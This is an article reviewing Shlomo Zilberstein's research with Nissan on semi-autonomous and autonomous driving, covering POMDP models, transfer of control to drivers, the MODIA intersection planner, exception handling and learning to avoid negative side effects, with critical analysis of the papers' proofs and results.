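# Shlomo Zilberstein's autonomous driving research with Nissan

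## Sharing the driving between a person and a machine (2010 to 2016)

Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist, joined the faculty of the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1993 and directs its Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab. According to UMass Amherst's profile, *Shlomo Zilberstein*, he studies what it means for a machine to be rational when it lacks the knowledge or the computing power to work out the best action. From 2017 he published on self-driving cars with researchers at Nissan's laboratory in Silicon Valley, chiefly Stefan Witwicki and Kyle Wray, who was Zilberstein's doctoral student until 2019. Zilberstein was already working on the competence of machines, the handover of control to people, and safety before the first joint paper appeared, although people who describe the collaboration often credit the industrial setting with turning him towards these subjects.

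### Decisions when part of the world is hidden

Nearly all of this research rests on one family of mathematical models. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision-maker that acts step by step, sees its current situation, and cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for taking that action there. The next state depends only on the present state and action, never on the earlier history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. To rank the actions one computes a Q-value for each, the expected long-run reward of taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Wray (2019), in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, the doctoral thesis that Zilberstein supervised, writes it as

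Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states, V(s′) is the expected reward from s′ onwards, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

A car at a blind corner can observe only part of its situation. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models such cases by adding a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state. The decision-maker acts on a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states, and its policy gives an action for every belief.

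Suppose a parked van blocks the view and the probability that another car is approaching behind it is 0.3. The sensor detects an approaching car 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the road is empty. If the sensor detects nothing, either it missed a real car (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06) or the road is clear (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63), so the probability of a hidden car falls to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.09. A detection would raise it to about 0.77.

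In this example, the car gains 10 points for getting through a clear intersection, loses 50 for pulling out in front of someone, and gets 0 for giving up on the turn. At a belief of 0.3, going at once has a Q-value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. Taking one sensor reading first loses 1 point for the delay. The sensor reports nothing with probability 0.69, and going is then worth about 4.8 points. If it reports a car, the best choice is to stay put for 0. Waiting for the reading therefore has a Q-value of 0.69 × 4.8 − 1, or about 2.3, which is better than going at once or giving up because the reading can change what the car does next.

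Such policies can be computed in practice for an MDP as long as it doesn't have too many states. A POMDP with a fixed number of steps belongs to a class of problems (PSPACE-complete) for which nobody knows an efficient general method, and with no limit on the steps, no algorithm can solve every case. Much of the engineering in the papers below goes into keeping the POMDPs small.

### When to call the supervisor

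*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, a 2010 paper by Mouaddib, Zilberstein and two colleagues, is about when a robot should call on the person supervising it. The four researchers worked at universities in Caen, Paris and Amherst. They had in mind military operators of several robots, but also listed "intelligent vehicles operating in heavy traffic" among the uses.

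Their model is an MDP whose state includes both the robot's state and the supervisor's level of attention, on a scale from 0 to n. The robot can request more attention, but the level rises only one step at a time, and the person can take the controls only at the top of the scale. A robot that will need help in a difficult area must therefore start asking before it gets there. The model penalizes use of the supervisor's attention, so asking all the time is also a poor policy. It also includes a probability that the supervisor will ignore a request. The person can hand control back at any moment.

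The team tried the method on a 7 × 7 grid in which some cells were hard for the robot to cross alone. The robot had to photograph three locations, and the operator's attention started at zero. Mouaddib and colleagues also reported that a real Koala robot drove itself through the free areas and asked for help in the messy ones. They gave no measurements, so the test shows that the method runs but gives little evidence of how well it performs.

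Four years later, the National Science Foundation awarded the University of Massachusetts $1.2 million for a project whose primary domain was semi-autonomous driving. The project ran from June 2014 to May 2019 and studied planning for systems that work alone in some conditions and need a person in others. Its abstract lists methods to represent and learn "competence models of the actors", smooth transfer of control, human error, and tests in two driving simulators. Neurotree, a database of academic careers, lists Claudia Goldman and Donald Fisher as investigators alongside Zilberstein. So Zilberstein already planned to study competence in 2014, although the learned model of competence he later published with Nissan researchers defined the word much more exactly.

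*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defined the terms for this work. Zilberstein observed that many machines sold as autonomous are semi-autonomous in practice. A Roomba vacuum cleaner, for example, may need a person to free it from a corner or carry it upstairs, but its plans don't account for that person. He wanted systems that plan for what people can do and how unreliably they do it. He defined safety for these systems in terms of live states and dead ends. A system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and at a dead end if it cannot. A Mars rover that has stopped to wait for instructions and keeps its battery charged is in a live state, while one with a flat battery that it cannot recharge is at a dead end. A strong semi-autonomous system always keeps itself safe, given some model of how people behave.

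The last condition, that people eventually respond, is an important assumption. Zilberstein wrote that a realistic model would have to allow for delays and mistakes. He drew on research into drivers that gives some idea of the delays involved. Drivers fail to slow down enough for a curve unless they scan it about five to eight seconds before they reach it, so a car that hands over control two seconds before the curve would probably make matters worse.

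### The handover model of 2016

In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2016), Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein turned these ideas into a working planner for a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones. Wray and Luis Pineda were both graduate students in the lab. Wray's thesis contains the full model.

The planner has two layers, and the upper one chooses the route. Its map is a network of intersections joined by roads, each with a travel time. Its state records the current intersection and who is in control, which can be the driver, the car, or nobody if the car is waiting at the roadside. At every intersection, the planner picks the next road and who should be in control from then on. An attempted handover may fail, so the planner needs the probability of failure before it commits to a route.

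Those probabilities come from the lower layer, a POMDP that works second by second. In one example, a car driving itself has 20 seconds left before a road it cannot handle. The hidden state is the driver's condition, such as attentive or distracted, and a face or eye tracker gives noisy evidence about it. The POMDP also tracks the seconds left, the last message and when it was sent. Each second the car can send a message, do nothing, or abort and pull over. A continuous alarm works well but irritates people, while a blinking light is more pleasant but less effective, and the penalties for sending messages reflect this. Aborting early carries a heavy penalty, and running out of time without a handover or an abort incurs that same penalty at every later step. Aborting in the last second carries no penalty. The optimal policy therefore keeps trying to reach the driver while there is time, then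 stops the car if the driver has not taken over.

Wray ran this policy many times in simulation and counted how often the handover succeeded and how often the car had to pull over. The route planner then uses those frequencies as its transition probabilities. Solving both layers as a single POMDP would have been far harder. For Pittsburgh, the smallest map in the experiments, it would have multiplied the number of states by 387, to about 76,000.

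For the proof, the three researchers gave "live state" a narrower meaning than it had in 2015. A state is live when whoever is in control can act there. A car driving itself on a road it cannot handle is not in a live state, even if a passenger could still intervene. Strong semi-autonomy means that the best policy, started from any live state, reaches only live states. Wray proved that the driving model has this property. The proof relies on the lower layer's optimal handover policy, which always aborts before time runs out, so the car is never in control when it enters a road it cannot drive. From every live state, some route still leads to the destination.

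The theorem depends on several generous assumptions in the model. The model assumes that the car can stop safely wherever a handover fails, which is a large assumption on a motorway bridge or in a tunnel. It also assumes that the driver can handle every road and, once in control, follows the planned route without error, so it omits the driver mistakes that Zilberstein had called for including in 2015. A driver who ignores the first requests must eventually respond, or the car stays at the roadside forever. The proof also requires the exact optimal policy for the POMDP, whereas Wray's experiments used a standard approximate solver. The result is still useful to an engineer because it shows that, if the car can always stop safely, an unresponsive driver causes delay but never leaves the car driving itself where it cannot.

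Wray tested the planner on OpenStreetMap road data from ten American cities. In each city he picked distant start and destination addresses, marked main roads with speed limits of 30 or more for autonomous driving, and ran 100 trials. He compared a driver alone, the car alone, and the two as a team. The table gives average travel times in seconds. The last column shows how much of the time the car drove itself on the parts of the team's route where it could.

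| City | Driver alone | Car alone | Team | Car in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 128 | no route | 128 | 13% |
| Baltimore | 146 | 232 | 154 | 46% |
| Boston | 136 | no route | 140 | 95% |
| Chicago | 99 | no route | 142 | 85% |
| Denver | 128 | no route | 132 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 120 | no route | 120 | 42% |
| New York | 294 | no route | 313 | 54% |
| Pittsburgh | 81 | no route | 89 | 8% |
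| San Francisco | 151 | 183 | 174 | 80% |
| Seattle | 111 | 138 | 111 | 0% |

The car alone could complete the trip in three of the ten cities, and the team could in all ten. Across the ten trips, the team took about 8% longer than the driver alone. The car did roughly half of the driving it could have done, though this share varied enormously between cities. The stated objective is to minimise travel time, with the preference for autonomy used only to break ties. A planner following that rule should never be slower than the driver alone, because it can always leave the driver in control. Yet the team was slower in seven cities, including by 43 seconds in Chicago. Autonomy seems to have had more weight in the experiments than in the formula, and Wray doesn't explain the discrepancy.

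The drivers in these trials were simulated. The lab also ran the handover POMDP in a driving simulator, with a real car in front of three large projection screens, and showed the car requesting a handover from a person busy reading. The Recorder (2016), a Massachusetts newspaper, reported on 17 July that the researchers had tested their work in simulator experiments. However, Wray's 2019 thesis reports no measurements of human drivers and still lists experiments with people in a full-scale simulator as future work. The researchers had to assume how real drivers would respond to the messages, and everything else in the model depended on that assumption.

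Zilberstein was also cautious in public, saying in the university's July 2016 press release that fully autonomous cars were still far off and that the more a car does for itself, the less ready its driver is to take over. Ten years later, the forecast has held up only in part. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Its cars keep to mapped service areas and can call on remote staff when they are stuck, so they are arguably semi-autonomous by the 2015 definition. The remark about drivers has held up better, and applies to every car whose owner has to supervise the automation from the driver's seat.

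The same press release credits "the auto industry" with supporting the research but names no company. The two-page version of the paper by Wray and colleagues acknowledges only the National Science Foundation grant. Nissan is an obvious candidate because Wray spent the summer of 2016 at the Nissan Research Center, but that is no evidence that the company paid for the lab's earlier work. According to Wray's news page, he was there from May, and the full paper on handovers had been accepted in April. At Nissan, Wray worked on a different problem, in which a car with no driver to call on must decide when to pull out at an intersection.

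## Deciding when to stop, edge forward or go at an intersection (2017)

The laboratory where Wray spent that summer was three years old. Nissan (2013) had opened it in Sunnyvale, California, with self-driving cars at the top of its list of projects. Its director, Maarten Sierhuis, explained its two later name changes to Cohen (2024) in *Inside Nissan's Advanced Technology Center in Silicon Valley*. The Nissan Research Center became the Alliance Innovation Lab in 2019, when Renault joined as a partner. Renault left in 2022, and the laboratory is now the Nissan Advanced Technology Center.

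Witwicki, Wray's colleague at Nissan, later sat on his thesis committee. According to the *Biography* on Kyle Wray's website, Wray returned to Nissan in the summer of 2017, joined full-time in June 2019, and had moved to the robotics company Robust AI by August 2022. The first joint paper was *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein, and Nissan supported the work.

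The paper is about how a car decides, from second to second, whether to stop, edge forward or go at an intersection. Other software picks the route and steers. The car has a map of the lanes, crosswalks and signs, but it can't know in advance how many cars and pedestrians it will meet. A hedge may hide some of them. Pedestrians step out where they shouldn't, and drivers roll through stop signs or give way when they don't have to. The onboard computer also has limited power, so the car can't work out a new plan for every combination of road users.

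### One small model for each road user

The method, MODIA (multiple online decision-components with interacting actions), splits the intersection into pairs, each made up of the car and one other road user. Engineers write and solve a small POMDP in advance for each kind of encounter, such as another car in a particular lane at a particular type of intersection. Solving one can take less than a minute. On the road, the car starts a copy of the right POMDP, called a decision component, for each road user it meets. Each component keeps its own belief about that road user and looks up the action that its ready-made policy recommends. An executor turns the recommendations into one action, which the car carries out. Each component then updates its belief using that action and the new sensor readings.

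The car also runs components for road users it can't see. The model of a lane includes the possibility that the lane is empty, so a component can assign a probability of, say, 0.3 to a car coming from behind a hedge. In one simulated test with a single pedestrian and no other cars, the car ran four components.

The paper's executor, the lexicographic executor action function (LEAF), ranks stop above edge and edge above go, and picks the highest-ranked action that any component recommends. A single recommendation to stop therefore stops the car, and the car goes only if every component recommends going.

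Modeling each other vehicle in a separate component makes the problem far smaller. In each component, the self-driving car can be in five locations, from approaching the intersection to having crossed it, and can have been there for a short or a long time, which makes 10 possibilities. The other vehicle also has five locations and two lengths of time, and it may or may not block the car's path and may or may not have priority, which makes 40. One component therefore has 10 × 40 = 400 states. A single POMDP covering three other vehicles would have 10 × 40³ = 640,000 states, while three separate components have 1,200 in total. Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein give a total of 795 because they first pruned each component to 265 states. Since the 640,000 figure is unpruned, it is fairer to compare it with 1,200, which is a reduction by a factor of more than 500.

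The drawback of this saving is that no component represents how the other road users affect one another. If a pedestrian is about to make the car on the left wait, the component for that car cannot take this into account.

The three researchers overstated the problem when they called single POMDPs of this size "unequivocally intractable". Computing a policy for every possible belief in advance is intractable, but in 2015 Haoyu Bai and colleagues in Singapore had already used one POMDP for all the pedestrians to drive a golf cart through a crowd, by sampling possible futures from the current belief only. Because the planning happens during the drive, their approach needs more computing power on board than MODIA, which does nearly all of its planning beforehand.

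### Regret, and what the proofs establish

To compare executors, the paper adds up the regret of all the active components. A component's regret is the expected reward it loses when the car does something other than what it recommended. For a chosen action a, the total at one moment is

r = Σ [Qᵢ(bᵢ, πᵢ(bᵢ)) − Qᵢ(bᵢ, a)],

where bᵢ is the belief of component i and πᵢ(bᵢ) is the action it recommends.

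In the paper's example, the car meets two other cars and a pedestrian and starts one component for each. The components for the first car and the pedestrian recommend stopping, and the one for the second car recommends going. LEAF stops the car. The two components that recommended stopping have no regret. The regret of the second car's component is Q₂(b₂, go) − Q₂(b₂, stop). If its Q-value is −6 for going and −8 for stopping, its regret is 2, and the total regret is also 2.

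The first of three propositions that follow assumes an oracle that reveals in advance which components will start and when each will end. According to the proposition, finding the best executor then takes work on the order of n²zmh, where n is the number of components, z the number of actions open to the car, m the maximum number of recommendations open to each component, and h the number of time steps. The proof relies on a count of about znm possible executors, which Wray repeated in his thesis but which looks far too low. An executor has to assign an action to every combination of recommendations. Two components with three possible recommendations each can produce nine combinations, so with three actions there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible executors, whereas znm is 18. With three components there are about 7.6 trillion, whereas znm is 27. A better search might not have to go through them all,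 but the one in the proof does. This matters little in practice because no car has such an oracle.

In the second proposition, the designers know only the probabilities of meeting various road users and upper limits on their number and on the time. Finding the best executor then means solving an MDP with a huge number of states. With 10 kinds of component and 8 components, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, ways to assign the kinds, but only 24,310 if mixes of road users that differ only in order are counted once. However, every component also has its own belief and its own start and end times, so the conclusion that this MDP can't be solved in practice seems safe.

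The third proposition is the one that matters for driving, because it justifies LEAF. Under this proposition, always taking the most cautious recommendation minimises regret at each moment if two conditions are met. First, if a component recommends going, its expected reward must not rise as the car acts more cautiously. Second, if the car acts less cautiously than a component recommends, that component must incur a "sufficient penalty".

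The penalty has to outweigh the losses of all the other components together, because regret is a sum, but the proof compares the components one at a time. Suppose that 101 components would each lose 1 if the car stopped, and one would lose 100 if it went. Stopping gives a regret of 101 and going gives 100, so LEAF is wrong to stop by the paper's own measure.

The problem arises with two road users as well as with 101. In the earlier example of the parked van, the car could go at once or first wait for a sensor reading. If the probability of a hidden car is lowered to 0.05, waiting is worth 7.05 points and going is worth 7.00. The component recommends waiting, but going would lower its value by only 0.05. If waiting would lower a second component's value by 1, going has less regret, but LEAF still waits. The difficulty is general because Q-values change gradually with belief. Close to the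 point where a recommendation switches from go to stop, the two actions are worth almost the same, so no large penalty can apply. The driving model therefore can't meet the conditions at every belief, although Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein assert that it meets them.

This is a better argument against the measure than against LEAF. A car that waits one second loses one second, however many components are running, but the sum counts that second once for each component that recommended going. The delays counted for many harmless road users can therefore outweigh the danger from one. A designer who puts safety first still has good reason to prefer LEAF, though not because it minimises regret.

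### Can one cautious vote leave the car stuck?

Each component's model favors crossing quickly, because it assigns a penalty of 1 to every step until the car has crossed. A collision has no separate penalty, but the car then stays where it is and the penalty accumulates forever. Edging forward also helps, since it improves the view and shows other drivers that the car is trying to go. But each component's plan assumes that the car will follow its recommendation, and LEAF doesn't account for how much overruling a component adds to its expected penalty. The car goes only when all the components recommend it at the same moment. If each did so 80% of the time, independently of the others, three components would all recommend going about half the time, and ten only 11% of the time. A single persistent false detection could hold the car indefinitely.

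The alternative is to combine the values that the components assign to each action. Maxime Bouton, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at Stanford did this in *Utility Decomposition with Deep Corrections for Scalable Planning under Uncertainty* (2018), which also starts from solutions for one road user at a time. One way is to add up the Q-values for each action and choose the action with the highest total. That action also has the least regret as the 2017 paper defines it, so by the paper's own criterion summing always picks the best action, while LEAF does so only sometimes. Another way is to give each action the lowest value that any component assigns to it, then choose the action with the highest of these. This is nearly as cautious as LEAF but takes account of how bad each outcome would be.

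Suppose one component assigns a value of 6 to stopping and 5.9 to going, while two others assign 6 to stopping and 9 to going. Going has the higher total, 23.9 to 18, but stopping has the higher minimum, 6 to 5.9. LEAF also stops. Neither adding the values nor taking the lowest captures how road users affect one another, so the Stanford team trained a neural network to correct the combined values. In their simulations of a car avoiding pedestrians, the correction improved performance considerably. LEAF still has practical advantages. It needs only a ranking of actions, so the values in different models don't have to be on the same scale, and an engineer can see at once which component stopped the car.

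### Six simulations and four drives

Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein tested MODIA in a commercial driving simulator, using real map data for six intersections. They compared it with two simple rule-followers that both obeyed the law. The cautious one waited until all other road users were more than 15 metres clear of the intersection, while the other ignored them. The table gives the time in seconds to get through each intersection.

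| Scenario | Ignores others | MODIA | Cautious | MODIA's saving over cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 16.7 | 21.1 | 30.1 | 30% |
| One vehicle and one pedestrian | 13.6 | 16.8 | 37.1 | 55% |
| One vehicle, pedestrians walking and running | 13.3 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 18% |
| Two vehicles | 13.2 | 19.0 | 20.9 | 9% |
| Bicycle crossing | 13.8 | 16.4 | 19.8 | 17% |
| Jaywalker | 14.4 | 17.7 | 24.3 | 27% |

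The scenarios contained eight potential incidents, and MODIA avoided all of them, while the car that ignored everyone had all eight. MODIA was also faster than the cautious rule every time, but by less than two seconds in the scenario with two vehicles, which calls for the most negotiation between drivers. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or how much the times varied, so a gap that small could be due to chance. Both baselines are easy to beat, and a comparison with another planner that reasons about hidden cars would have been more informative. No scenario had more than three other road users, so the results give little evidence about whether the car would get stuck in a crowd.

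MODIA also ran on a Nissan prototype on public roads. In his thesis, Wray describes four 2017 drives in Sunnyvale and Mountain View. One was in ordinary traffic at a three-way stop. In the other three, researchers played some or all of the other road users.

At a four-way stop, the prototype arrived at the same time as two other vehicles. It edged forward, gave way to the vehicle opposite, edged forward again, gave way to the vehicle on the left when that set off first, and then crossed. At a T-junction where a hill and foliage hid the road to the left, it edged forward until it could see a car coming, let the car pass, and pulled out once it had a clear view. In the last drive, a pedestrian began to cross after the prototype had entered the intersection, and the prototype stopped before the far crosswalk.

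These drives show that the method can run in a real car and that edging forward works as intended. Wray reports no measurements from them, such as the number of attempts or how often a safety driver stepped in, so the drives don't show how reliable the car was.

### Patents, products and Nissan's change of method

In August 2021 the US patent office granted Nissan, Renault and the University of Massachusetts a patent on the idea, Witwicki, Wray and Zilberstein's *Autonomous vehicle operational management scenarios* (2021). It covers a vehicle that runs a "scenario-specific operational control evaluation module instance", a term that means nearly the same as "decision component". Two months earlier the same inventors had received a patent on using driving experience to improve the models, *Reinforcement and model learning for vehicle operation* (2021).

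A patent is weak evidence of use, particularly from this laboratory. Sierhuis told Cohen that the laboratory measures its success by patentable technology and published research, and that turning advanced research into viable products is difficult. He also said it had adapted software for driverless cars to driver-assistance systems, but he didn't name the algorithms. According to Wray's biography, his models were "deployed" on Nissan's autonomous vehicles, while the research summary on his website refers more narrowly to the prototype. MODIA was certainly patented and used in a prototype, but none of this evidence shows that it was used in a car that Nissan sold.

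Nissan has since chosen a very different method for the cars it sells. In April 2025 it announced that the next generation of ProPILOT, its driver-assistance system, would use software from Wayve, a London company that trains neural networks to drive from sensor data. Nissan would add its own lidar system to help avoid collisions, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nissan to unveil next-gen ProPILOT with advanced AI by 2027*. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation* describes prototypes driving in central Tokyo by September, each with 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar. In December the two companies signed an agreement covering mass production, with the first model due in Japan in fiscal year 2027, according to Nissan Insider's *Nissan and Wayve sign agreements to deliver next generation driver assistance technology*.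 Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, reported that Nissan and Mercedes-Benz both invested in Wayve's $1.2 billion funding round in 2026, and that Mercedes-Benz has since chosen Wayve's software for its own cars.

The 2017 paper had dismissed this family of methods, describing neural networks that map raw images to controls as slow to train and prone to fail quickly in novel situations. Its example, DeepDriving (2015), was a poor one because that system estimated distances to lane markings and other cars and left the driving to a separate controller. The criticism was reasonable for the networks of the time, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what carmakers would want. Still, Nissan's choice doesn't establish which method is safer at an intersection, because ProPILOT assists a driver who can step in when the network makes a mistake, whereas MODIA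 had to decide by itself.

Nissan hasn't abandoned the older approach, at least in research. Its undated page on the laboratory, which links to a Nissan story from November 2025, still lists POMDPs among its methods. In August 2025 the company received a patent for Vazquez-Chanlatte and Witwicki's *Learning constraints over beliefs in autonomous vehicle operations* (2025), which uses people's demonstrations to learn limits on what a car should do given its beliefs. Nissan also hasn't given up on driverless cars. Business Quarter's *Nissan takes autonomous driving research onto UK roads* (2026) describes a £3 million project in Cambridge to study driverless passenger services.

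The complaint about novel situations also applies to MODIA, because each component can account only for possibilities that its designers wrote into the model. The model for another vehicle contains five locations, two lengths of time, and whether that vehicle has priority or is in the way. It has no state for a police officer waving traffic through against the signs. In 2019 Zilberstein and the Nissan researchers addressed this weakness with exception handlers, separate decision processes that start when the assumptions of normal driving seem to have failed.

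## Situations and harms that the car's model leaves out (2019 to 2022)

*Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (2019) describes a car that keeps checking whether the assumptions behind its normal driving still hold. "Metareasoning" means reasoning about one's own decision-making, and here the car reasons about which decision process should control it. Justin Svegliato and Joydeep Biswas, both at the University of Massachusetts, wrote the paper with Zilberstein, Wray and Witwicki, and Nissan paid for part of the research.

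The normal process in the paper only plans a route. Its states are intersections, its actions are the roads between them, and it leaves out anything that might block the way. Describing an obstacle takes 40 states, because the car can be in five positions relative to it (stuck behind it, passing, passing with caution, in collision or clear), the lanes to the left and right can each be open or closed, and the obstacle may or may not be blocking the road. A single model of 30 intersections and three kinds of obstacle would have 30 × 40³ states, or 1.92 million. Using separate models reduces this to 30 + 3 × 40 = 150, plus 16 for the model that chooses between them.

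This comparison overstates the advantage of separate models. The factor of 40³ arises only if all three obstacles can be present at once, and the 2019 car can't handle that either, since Svegliato and colleagues left simultaneous exceptions to future work. A single model that allowed at most one obstacle at a time would need 30 × (1 + 3 × 40) = 3,630 states, so most of the reduction in states comes from ruling out combinations. The better argument for separate models is that engineers can add a handler for a new kind of obstacle without rebuilding the rest.

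### How the car chooses a handler

A small POMDP makes the choice. Its hidden state is the kind of exception the car faces: no obstacle, a static one, a dynamic one that stops and goes, or an erratic one. The model also tracks how long the car has been waiting. The car can wait, edge forward to learn more, or start a decision process. The regular driving process runs for a fixed period and then returns control to the POMDP, while an exception handler runs until it finishes. Each process ends with a signal, for example that it succeeded or that something is still blocking the road, which the car uses to update its belief. Only one process drives at a time, whereas MODIA's components all run at once.

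Each class of obstacle has its own handler. A default handler covers anything else by transferring control to the driver, at a high cost.

The POMDP represents each process by four profiles and leaves out what happens inside it. The transition profile gives the probability of each waiting time after the process has run, and the exception profile gives the probability of each exception, including none. The cost profile gives the expected cost of running the process, and the indicator profile gives the probability of each signal. Suppose the handler for static obstacles gets past a parked car 95% of the time and leaves the waiting time "short" 80% of the time. The model multiplies the two, so the probability of a clear road after a short wait is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. An engineer who replaces a handler's planner with hand-written rules therefore only has to update the handler's profiles.

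The paper illustrates the design with a route past a parked car, a garbage truck and an animal. The regular process drives the car until it signals an obstacle. If the obstacle stays still, the belief that it is static grows stronger, and the car starts the handler for static obstacles. That handler's policy is to pass at once, because a parked car is unlikely to move. The regular process then resumes.

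The garbage truck may look like another parked car at first. Suppose the car assigns a probability of 0.6 to a static obstacle, 0.3 to a dynamic one and 0.1 to an erratic one. It waits, and the truck moves. If the probability of observing movement is 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 for these three types, the probability of a static obstacle falls to about 0.12 and that of a dynamic one rises to about 0.58. The car then starts the dynamic handler, which passes the truck cautiously. For the animal, the erratic handler stops the car and waits for the animal to leave. If the car picks the wrong handler, it receives a signal that the road is still blocked and can try another handler or call the driver.

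### What "strong" and "robust" guarantee

A strong handler always resolves its exception from any state, while a conditionally strong handler does so only from some states. The whole system is robust if, for every exception in every state, at least one handler of either kind is certain to work.

Svegliato and colleagues argue that all their obstacle handlers are strong because the autonomous car can always stop to avoid a collision and go once the obstacle has moved. This argument fails for a parked car, which they define as permanently stationary. The proof holds only because the model gives even a static obstacle some chance of moving. On a real road, the autonomous car would have to pass the parked one, which it could do only once a lane opened.

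Robustness follows directly from the strength of the handlers, but it covers only the three kinds of obstacle the designers listed. It also means only that a suitable handler exists, so a car that mistakes an animal for a parked car may still start the wrong one.

### Twelve obstacles in simulation, three on the road

The simulated route had 12 obstacles, three of each kind and three that only the driver could deal with. A car with no handlers failed at all of them. The other cars finished the route without a collision or an endless wait.

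| Handlers available | Calls on the driver | Time the car drove itself | Route time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 12 | 51.4% | 750.2 |
| Driver, static | 9 | 60.3% | 700.0 |
| Driver, static, dynamic | 6 | 72.0% | 649.8 |
| Driver, static, dynamic, erratic | 3 | 84.3% | 599.5 |

Each new handler saves about 50 seconds, or 16.7 for each of the three calls it makes unnecessary. A handover took 8 seconds, so the saving per call is roughly the time needed to give the driver control and take it back. Dealing with the obstacle itself seems to have taken equally long whether the car or the driver did it. The table therefore measures the time lost by calling the driver and is little evidence of how well the handlers drive. The design depends on identifying the obstacle correctly, so it would have been more useful to know how often the car chose the wrong handler, but the paper doesn't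 report this or the number of runs.

The team also ran the complete system on a prototype on a real road, with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. They reported that it was effective but gave no measurements.

### Harm that the car doesn't notice

An exception handler needs some sign that normal driving has failed. A car that speeds through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian gets no such sign, because it arrives on time and its model contains nothing about splashing. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) calls this a negative side effect, meaning an undesirable effect that the system's model leaves out. Sandhya Saisubramanian was a student at the University of Massachusetts, and Ece Kamar worked at Microsoft Research.

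Some of their cases could count as exceptions too. In Boston, seagulls that wouldn't move stopped self-driving cars until developers added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle them. But most of the research deals with side effects that don't stop the system from finishing its task, and these are harder to spot during design.

In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed that the car learn a penalty for side effects after deployment. The fullest account is in their 2022 paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. The car first collects feedback. A person might approve or reject single actions, correct the car during a drive, or demonstrate a drive. The car can also explore in a simulator that supplies penalties. A statistical model then predicts the penalty in situations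 that the feedback didn't cover, and the car plans again with two objectives, putting its task ahead of avoiding side effects.

With that order alone, the car could avoid harm only by choosing among equally good ways of doing its task. Slack, written δ, lets the car give up a limited amount of performance. If V* is the best expected reward for the task, the car may use any policy with an expected reward of at least V* − δ.

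In the 2022 driving experiment, crossing a cell of the map costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. On a route of 20 cells with three puddles, one of them beside a pedestrian, for example, driving fast all the way costs 20 and incurs penalties of 20. With a slack of 1, the car can slow down once, beside the pedestrian, which raises the cost to 21 and halves the penalty to 10. With a slack of 3, it slows for every puddle, at a cost of 23 and no penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues find the minimum slack needed to avoid every penalty by solving the task twice, once normally and once with all harmful actions disabled, and taking the difference in cost.

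Their rule for applying the slack is much stricter than this example suggests. To keep the total loss within δ, it limits the loss at each step to (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.95 and a slack of 3, the limit is 0.15, but slowing for one puddle loses 1. Under that rule, the car couldn't slow down at all unless the slack was at least 20. The researchers don't explain how they applied the slack in their experiments, but they presumably did so more loosely, since the simulated cars did learn to avoid much of the harm.

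The method always puts the task ahead of avoiding undesirable effects, which is a larger obstacle to calling this work safety research. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that this priority is wrong for safety-critical harm and restrict the method to effects that are undesirable but tolerable.

### Which feedback works

The driving experiment used five maps of 15 × 15 cells, with puddles and pedestrians in different places, and averaged the results over 100 trials. For comparison, one car ignored side effects and another knew every penalty in advance. Asking for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the harm after 500 answers, and so did strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action. Lenient approval did worse because the person objected only to severe harm, so the car never learned about mild harm. Corrections needed the fewest samples but require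 someone to watch the whole drive. Demonstrations didn't always help, even in larger numbers, because they didn't cover places the demonstrator never went.

These results depend on the car being able to represent the cause of the harm. When the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's state, it could learn the penalty only from its speed, and it performed worse. Such a car can learn that driving fast is sometimes bad, but it cannot learn where.

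### Changing the road instead

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, avoided this difficulty by changing the environment instead of the car's model. The car shares sample drives with a person, who estimates the harm and picks the change with the highest utility, defined as the reduction in penalties minus the cost of the change. The car then plans again. If the change would raise the cost of the car's task beyond the allowed slack, the person drops that change and tries another.

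In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's driving example, hitting a deep pothole at speed carries a penalty of 5. Filling it costs 2, and lowering the speed limit costs 0.5 per pothole. Subtracting the cost from the penalty avoided gives filling a utility of 3 and the lower limit 4.5 for one car, or 498 and 499.5 for 100 cars. The researchers suggest lowering the limit on quiet roads and filling potholes on busy ones, but with these costs the lower limit has the higher utility however busy the road is, because the formula leaves out the time that drivers lose. Filling is the better choice only where slower driving would exceed a car's slack.

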